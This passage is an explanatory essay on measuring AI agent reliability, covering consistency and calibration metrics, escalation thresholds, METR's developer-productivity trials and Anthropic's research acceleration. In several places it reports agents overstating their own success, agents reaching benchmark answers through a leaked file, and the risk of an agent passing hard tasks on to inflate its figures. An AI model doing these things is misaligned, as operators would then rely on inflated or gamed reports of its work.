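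A correction can also leave a result too uncertain to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a comparison of two conditions for an automatic scorer's errors. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so it didn't establish which condition was better. The correction assumed that the scorer made similar mistakes in the 288 audited cases and the 300 separate cases in the comparison. A larger audit of the same kind would have narrowed the interval but still relied on that assumption.

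## Whether the agent will succeed on the next task

The audit estimated the invented shop's true success rate at about 79 percent. That rate is an average over many requests, but the agent will handle any single request either correctly or incorrectly. The shop can predict the outcome of a single request better than the average does if the agent fails on the same kinds of request each time, or if something observable, such as the agent's stated confidence, helps identify the requests it will get wrong.

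### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70 percent of their runs. Agent A has a 70 percent chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 70 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

Three measures describe an agent's results over repeated runs of the same task. If p is the agent's success rate on the task, its chance of succeeding in all of k runs (pass^k) is p^k, and its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues use, is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. An evaluator calculates each measure for every task and then averages over the tasks.

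| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| pass^5 | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16 | 1 |

Pass@5 suits work that allows several attempts and a reliable way to recognize a good one. If Agent A writes five patches and sound tests identify one that works, it almost always succeeds. Pass^5 suits work in which every attempt counts, such as refunds, because a shop can't issue a refund five times and keep only the best attempt. Outcome consistency helps diagnose failures because it shows whether they recur on the same tasks.

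For a single new task, both agents have a 70 percent chance of success until somebody learns which tasks Agent B can't do. If the shop finds that Agent B fails on every order in a foreign currency, it can send those orders to a clerk and trust the agent with the rest. It can't do the same with Agent A, whose failures follow no pattern. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two kinds of agent, so Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for running each task several times.

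Small numbers of runs distort these measures. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, estimating pass^5 as 0.8⁵ gives 33 percent. This method overestimates pass^5 on average, because errors in the measured success rate don't cancel out when the rate is raised to the fifth power. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five runs that contain only successes, which is 56 out of 252, or 22 percent. Outcome consistency has a similar bias. With five runs per task, Agent A would score about 0.33 on average rather than 0.16, and an agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each run would score 0.2 rather than 0.

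### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency is the average of three scores. One is outcome consistency, and the other two measure whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time and whether its resource use is stable. The score for resource use is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of each resource (cost, time or number of calls) divided by its mean, averaged over the resources. If the standard deviation averages 20 percent of the mean, the score is 0.82.

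Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1).

The researchers calculate this ratio for faults in the agent's tools, changes to data formats and reworded instructions, then average the results. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 72 percent when users phrase the same requests differently scores 0.9 for rewording (72 divided by 80).

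Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Its score is 1 minus the Brier score, a measure of forecast error explained below. The overall score is

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3.

The researchers leave safety out of this average because an average could hide rare disasters. They treat safety as a constraint that an agent has to meet regardless of its other scores.

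One objection to the framework is that developers could just work on accuracy, since an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but point out that none exists, and that agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also concede that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless.

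### Reliability and accuracy in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that earlier researchers had not found faulty. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the developer allowed it. The team also reworded each task in five ways, gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing, and asked the agents to rate their confidence when they finished.

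Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the later additions GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Reliability also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

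Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from how the scores work. Average accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness, which leaves it little room to improve. It also scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. Similarly, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that this old model succeeded in 20.5 percent of runs on τ-bench and scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. GPT-5.2 succeeded three times as often and scored 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page. The consistency score can therefore rise only modestly when an agent becomes much more useful to its operator, because consistent success has replaced consistent failure.

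The most accurate agent on the dashboard has an outcome consistency of 0.85. Over five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one result differs from the rest and 0.04 if the results split three to two, so an average of 0.85 means the agent had mixed results on between 16 and 23 percent of tasks. The accuracy figures don't show this inconsistency. On those tasks, an operator who tested the agent once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

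Agents handled broken tools well, and eight of the 15 lost no accuracy when the researchers injected faults. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning did more damage, reducing agents' accuracy by 4 to 24 percent. A shop that tests its agent on neatly written requests may therefore overestimate its accuracy on the requests customers actually type.

(Anyone comparing these figures with the study's early preprint will find them much higher for outcome consistency. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after four readers spotted the mistake. They also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their workspace and through copies online, and they closed those routes.)

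### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the agent succeeds on 90 percent of the tasks given a 90 percent chance of success, and likewise for every other percentage. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher forecasts than failures. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

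The table shows three invented forecasters of the same 100 tasks, of which 70 succeed.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% for every task | Yes | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Inflated | 99% for the 70 successes, 90% for the 30 failures | No | 1.00 | 0.243 |
| Two-level | 90% for 60 tasks, of which 54 succeed, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 succeed | Yes | 0.79 | 0.150 |

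The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If a task's true chance of success is p, a forecast of c has an expected score of

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the term (c − p)², which is smallest when c equals p. Statisticians call the score a proper scoring rule because a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating.

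The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator identify which tasks will fail. The inflated forecaster has the worst Brier score but ranks the tasks perfectly. An operator who kept records would soon notice that "90 percent" means failure, and could then predict every result. Rescaling forecasts in this way can correct bad calibration, but it can't give a forecaster the ability to distinguish tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail.

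The difference between Agents A and B also affects how accurate a forecast can be. Agent A has the same chance of success on every task, so nobody can improve on the constant forecast before the run starts. A forecaster who understood Agent B's weaknesses could predict every one of its results correctly.

The Brier score depends on both the agent's accuracy and how well it predicts its own success. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time and always states 95 percent confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and therefore a predictability of 0.95 in the Rabanser framework, even if it cannot tell which tasks it will fail. Calibration and discrimination are therefore worth examining separately. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models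 did worse. Faulty answer keys also distort these measures, because an agent that is rightly confident in correct work will seem overconfident if the grader rejects it.

### How well agents predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of three models to forecast whether each model would succeed on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before the run, the copy could read the task and the code. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch, but it couldn't run any tests. In a variation, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before giving a number.

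| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the average forecasts were far too high. The forecasts were also poor at separating the tasks the agent would complete from those it would fail, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64 before the run and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. Seeing the patch seemed to make the forecasts slightly less informative, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

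The researchers also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average forecast fell from 58 to 37 and then to 17 percent. Its confidence dropped slightly more in runs that went on to succeed (by 46 points on average) than in runs that failed (38 points), so such a fall would be a poor reason for an operator to stop a run.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the benchmark. OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, mostly in ways that make good solutions fail. Suppose the same share of these 100 tasks were broken, every attempt at them failed the tests, and the agents would otherwise have solved them as often as the rest. The true success rates would then be about 50, 31 and 39 percent. Those rates would still be well below the forecasts of 73, 77 and 61 percent, but the gap would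 shrink by about 39 percent for GPT and 34 percent for Claude.

Looking for bugs brought the forecasts closer to reality at roughly twice the cost ($0.52 per task instead of $0.23). For GPT, it lowered the forecasts for good and bad patches by the same amount, so it didn't help tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by rescaling GPT's ordinary forecasts, which cut the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the rescaled forecasts were not much more useful than the constant forecaster's.

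The agent doing the work doesn't seem to be much better at predicting whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a forecast after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, and only four were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after their first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5, but the studies used different models, and Opus 4.5 was watching the work rather than doing it.

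Newer models have the same weakness. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected stated confidence from 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on 750 questions about patients' medical records. On the half of the cases used to compare the systems, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and was essentially unrelated to accuracy. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC but one of the lowest success rates.

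Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks and rewarded it according to whether the whole attempt succeeded. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate didn't fall. The model learned to recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such training should therefore help more with an agent like B, whose failures are confined to particular tasks, than with one like A.

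Hathidara's paper also shows how easily a forecast can look better than it is. In a separate test on recorded attempts at household tasks, text games and online shopping, the trained model's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79 to 0.86, because attempts that have already run long are more likely to fail. An operator should check that a confidence signal does better than a step counter before paying for it.

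A developer can also predict success from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that internal activity predicted success more accurately than the text the models produced. The models were small and open, and an operator who rents a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity.

### Sending uncertain tasks to a person

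An operator can use a forecast to decide which tasks an agent completes alone. Suppose a review by a person costs r, an uncorrected error costs e, and reviewers make no mistakes. If the agent's chance of being right is p, letting it act has an expected cost of (1 − p)e. Review is cheaper when (1 − p)e is greater than r, so the operator should send a task to a person whenever

p < 1 − r/e.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is best if the agent's confidence is accurate, and that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected cost.

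If a review costs the shop $4 and a mistake costs it $20, the threshold is 80 percent. The table applies this threshold to the three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Tasks reviewed (of 100) | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 0 | $400 |
| Inflated | 0 | 30 | $600 |
| Two-level | 40 | 6 | $280 |

The inflated forecaster does the most damage because its forecasts never fall below 90 percent, so the shop reviews nothing. If the shop used the forecaster's past record to raise the threshold to 95 percent, it would review exactly the 30 failures, at a cost of $120. The shop needs to set the threshold using records of what happened at each level of confidence, rather than taking the agent's percentages literally.

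Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence reduced models' profits in an experiment with simulated contracts. Each model could accept or decline a series of coding jobs, half of which it was capable of doing. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. A model that accepted only the jobs it could do would have earned an average of 50 cents per offer, while one that accepted every job would have earned nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses, accepted about half of the jobs by the fifth offer and made more money, although it had become no better at telling which jobs it could do.

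Operators can't safely let the model choose the threshold either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models an estimate of how likely their prediction was to be right and asked them whether to act on the prediction or refer it to a person. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to refer when the estimate was about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, reached that point at about 91 percent. Stating the relative costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 65 to 87 percent. A small model trained to work out the expected costs made almost no mistakes, but it needed an accurate estimate. Without one, it made up a figure, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84 percent.

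Reviewers also make mistakes. If the agent handles a share s of the tasks alone and gets a fraction a of them right, and reviewers get a fraction h of the others right, the combined success rate is

R = s × a + (1 − s) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues used this formula to compare how much review different systems need. They assumed clinicians would be right 90 percent of the time. They chose each system's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was at least 76 percent.

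GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5 also had a higher combined success rate, at 85.6 percent compared with 82.8. An operator looking only at accuracy would have expected no difference between them. If Sonnet 5's confidence had carried no information, the same amount of review would have produced a combined rate of only about 78 percent.

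Comparisons at a single target are rough, because a system that uses only a few confidence values has only a few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person. Even Qwen-3.7-Plus, which had the best discrimination, needed review in 61.9 percent of cases, because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary.

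GLM-5.2 needed review in 10.9 percent of cases and had an estimated combined rate of 76.2 percent, but it didn't qualify because the lower end of its interval was below the target. At a target of 85 percent, every system needed review in more than 90 percent of cases. This is mostly because the researchers added a five-point safety margin when choosing thresholds, which raised the requirement to 90 percent, the same rate they had assumed for the clinicians. No clinician reviewed the referred cases, which may well be harder than average for people too.

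Stricter thresholds for letting an agent act alone don't always prevent enough errors to justify the extra referrals. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* reports a September 2026 test of an automatic system for deciding when an agent should act alone. At a threshold of 50 percent, 250 of the 251 decisions made without referral were valid. Raising the threshold to 95 percent cut the share of decisions made without referral from 69 to 44 percent, although there was only one recoverable error left to prevent.

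Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an agent that recognizes a gap in its reasoning and refers the task to a person has behaved reliably. A test that counts every referral as a failure would penalize that agent, but if every referral counted as a success, an agent could get full marks by referring every task. The shop could have a clerk check a sample of referred requests to see whether the agent would have got them wrong.

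## Whether the agent made a difference

The invented shop gains little from its agent handling a refund correctly if a clerk would have issued the same refund on the same day. The agent's effect is the difference it makes to the outcome and to the time people spend, including time reviewing and correcting its work.

Suppose a clerk working alone needs ten minutes per request, or 167 hours for the month's 1,000 requests. With the agent, a clerk spends five minutes reviewing each case, which takes 83 hours, and 20 minutes repairing each of the agent's 212 mistakes, which takes another 71. If customers are equally well served either way, the agent saves 13 hours, or about 8 percent. Leaving out review and repair would make the saving appear to be all 167 hours. If each review took six minutes instead of five, the shop would lose time by using the agent.

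### Random assignment and before-and-after comparison

For any one request, let Y₁ be the outcome if the agent handles it and Y₀ the outcome if a clerk does. The effect on that request is Y₁ − Y₀, but the shop only ever sees one of the two. It can compare the agent's requests with the clerks' requests, but the difference between the two averages has two parts:

observed difference = (average effect on the agent's requests) + (average Y₀ for the agent's requests − average Y₀ for the clerks' requests).

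The second part is selection bias. Suppose the shop gives the agent the simple requests and it gets 90 percent of them right, while the clerks get 80 percent of the hard ones right. The agent seems ten points better. But if the clerks would have got 95 percent of the simple requests right, the agent's effect is −5 points, and selection bias adds 15 points because the agent's requests were easier.

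Random assignment removes this bias. If software randomly assigns each request to the agent or the clerks as it arrives, both will on average receive equally hard requests, so the second part of the formula averages zero. Chance differences remain, but the standard error accounts for them.

A before-and-after comparison can mistake the effect of other changes for the effect of the agent. Suppose clerks handled 85 percent of requests correctly in November, and the agent took over in December and handled 79 percent correctly. If the Christmas rush would have reduced the clerks to 75 percent, the agent improved December's result by four points, even though it was six points lower than November's. November records, however many the shop has, can't show how the clerks would have done in December.

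### Two trials with software developers

METR (2026) has run two randomized trials of AI tools with experienced open-source developers. In each trial, developers described the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, with 16 developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

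The slowdown finding is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The developers' mistake is still a useful warning. They had just done the work themselves, with and without AI, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped, and their estimates of its effect were off by about 40 percentage points.

Even at the time, the trial couldn't establish how AI affected developers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as trial results do in medicine and economics. The plausible range ran from developers taking 55 percent less time with AI to taking 193 percent more.

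METR began the second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

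Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### How refusals biased the second trial

Some developers declined to join the trial because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR in a survey that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

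Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submitted, but those tasks weren't representative of their work. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to 50 of them and cuts the other 50 to two hours each, so it reduces the total from 1,000 hours to 600, a saving of 40 percent. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 27 percent. Losing the developers who are keenest on AI also lowers the measured saving.

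Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. This problem is more serious because it undermines the random assignment. If developers mostly abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks without AI would be easier than those with it, which would again make AI look less useful than it was.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led some developers to refuse who would otherwise have agreed to work without AI. The recorded task times had also become less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

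An outside reanalysis gives a rough idea of how much the missing work might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6 percent of time overall, with savings of 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest. For the developer who seemed to benefit most, the estimate was 25 percent. The overall estimate rose to 20 percent when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest savings. No calculation of this kind can correct the estimate, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. If AI would have shortened those tasks far more than any that developers submitted, even 20 percent is too low.

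### Self-reported gains in speed and value

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three different questions about how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

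People can truthfully report a large gain in speed and a much smaller one in value if AI changes which tasks they do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May, distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on data analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten building dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 20 hours of analysis.

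| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 40/30 | 1.3 times |
| Speed on everything the researcher now does | (40 + 90)/40 | 3.3 times |
| Value of the week's work | (40 + 20)/40 | 1.5 times |

The researcher could truthfully claim to be working more than three times as fast, but would be producing far less than three times the value.

There are also reasons to doubt the reports of value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

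Respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so the respondents' estimate could still be right. But the survey doesn't include a measurement that could confirm or refute it. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, though the experiments mostly tested older tools.

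### One fixed task, two models

In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot with a different design. Everyone could use AI, and all participants had the same task, so nobody could keep awkward tasks out of the trial. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, which makes it 1.8 times as fast.

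This design should reduce refusals, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people slower than working by hand, Fable 5 could be 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 and still save little or no time. That is unlikely, but the pilot doesn't rule it out. The result also comes from a single task that is easy to measure, since anyone can time a script. Comparing the two models is the right choice for an operator that already uses an agent and is deciding whether to pay for a newer one.

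### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also lists employee surveys. METR's own description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes training metrics, the company's analyses of its speedup and forecasts for a future model.

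Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration differ widely depending on whether they are based on activity, self-reports or measured progress. The activity figure comes from Anthropic's own publications, not METR's assessment.

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times | Activity |
| Staff votes on how much faster AI makes them | About 12 times | Self-report |
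| Growth in benchmark scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | Measured progress |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the count of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Code counts share a weakness with the token rankings at Meta and Amazon, though Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the amount of code they write. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

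Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the self-reported figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

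In its published measurement, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

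Because this is a before-and-after comparison, an unusually slow period before October 2025 would make the speedup look larger, and hiring or better methods might have raised the pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI, so AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

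The staff's figure of 12 doesn't necessarily contradict METR's figure of 2, because researchers' labour is only one ingredient of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, sets out the argument (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Overall progress can then double only if progress on methods triples, because

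0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Researchers also need compute to test new methods. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments),

so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster.

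That is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the agreement doesn't confirm either number. Cotra describes the estimate as very uncertain, and modest changes to the assumptions would change it a lot. It is also unclear from the polls whether staff were thinking of all their work or only the parts that AI speeds up most.

Outsiders can't check the most important inference, that AI caused the faster progress. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also redacted. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend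 but must trust METR about much of the explanation.

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a December 4 letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions on Anthropic's behalf but declined to hand over the unredacted report. Anthropic says that publishing the details could speed up other developers. White accepts that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

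### Trials an ordinary operator can run

An ordinary business can run a cleaner trial than METR's in one respect, because it decides who does which work. Volunteers can keep their tasks out of a trial, but the shop's refund requests come from customers, so they arrive whatever its staff think of the assignment.

The simplest trial is to assign requests at random, half to the agent and half to clerks. The same auditors should judge both groups without knowing who handled each request, and the shop should record all the time people spend. Each request should count in the group it was first assigned to. If the agent passes a difficult request to a clerk, the result and the clerk's time still belong to the agent's group. Otherwise, the agent could improve its figures by passing on hard requests.

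Suppose the shop assigns 500 requests to each group, and auditors find that the agent handled 79 percent correctly and the clerks 85 percent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.79 × 0.21/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the clerks' lead therefore runs from about 1 to 11 points. The shop could be fairly sure that the clerks are more accurate, but not by how much. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference, it would need about 2,700 requests in each group, which would take more than five months.

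Assigning requests at random to the agent or to clerks measures the agent's effect on accuracy well, but its effect on waiting times less well. When the agent takes half of the requests, the clerks have shorter queues, so their customers wait less than they would in a shop with no agent. The comparison therefore understates how much time the agent saves customers.

Staggered introduction deals with this by giving the agent to whole teams at different times. Suppose the shop has four regional teams with separate queues and adds the agent to one team each month, in random order. In the first month, the average wait for a refund falls from 30 hours to 20 in the team with the agent. It also falls from 30 to 26 in the other three, because the Christmas rush has ended. The estimated effect of the agent is a reduction of 10 − 4 = 6 hours, whereas the estimate from a before-and-after comparison would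 have been 10 hours.

This estimate assumes that the first team's wait would also have fallen by four hours without the agent. Choosing the order at random makes that a fair assumption on average. But with only four teams, one clerk's resignation could easily distort the result, no matter how many requests the teams handle. The shop also has to collect its evidence before the last team gets the agent, because after that it has no team left for comparison.

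METR has considered a similar design for developers, in which each person uses AI for all tasks or for none. This stops people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it makes them more likely to refuse to take part, and the study needs more participants to detect the same effect. An employer can require people to take part, but it would still have to check that the group without AI wasn't secretly using it.

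If working without the agent is no longer practical, the shop can randomly assign requests to the current agent or a new version, much as METR's pilot did with two models. This comparison shows whether the upgrade is worth paying for, but not whether the shop should have an agent at all.

A cheaper option is to measure how long work takes with AI and estimate how long it would have taken without it. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes doing this with about 50 tasks, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model. METR's *Notes* describe a similar attempt, which used 5,305 logs of its staff's work with Claude Code to put an upper limit on their gains. Both methods still require someone to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, and the developers in METR's first trial estimated badly even for tasks they had just finished.

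## What a report to the operator should say

The manager of the invented shop has to decide what the refund agent may do next month. The shop's software could easily produce this report:

> 940 requests resolved. 14,000 actions taken.

Both counts are accurate, but they don't help with the decision. The 940 is the agent's own tally, and the audit suggests the agent handled only about 788 of the 1,000 requests correctly. A manager who relied on this report might well let the agent work unsupervised.

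### What the report needs

A better report would begin by stating the outcome the shop wanted. Otherwise, readers will decide for themselves what "resolved" means. Finance may assume the money arrived, while customer service may assume the customer stopped writing.

The report also has to state its estimand, the exact quantity it is estimating. Without that, someone planning January's staffing will treat "79 percent" as a forecast, when it describes only December's requests.

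Every request has to appear in the report, including those the agent abandoned or never received. Suppose 1,040 requests arrived in December. Staff sent 40 in foreign currencies straight to clerks, and the agent took the other 1,000 but never reported resolving 60 of them. If all 60 went wrong and somebody dropped them from the count as "incomplete", the success rate would rise from 78.8 to 83.8 percent even though the work hadn't improved. If the report left out the 40, the manager wouldn't learn that the agent has no record with foreign currencies.

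The report should describe the grader and give the error rates the audit found. Without them, the check's 86 percent pass rate looks like a success rate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to disclose how far people audited any automated scoring. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision in the log, which would let an auditor see later why a bad refund passed.

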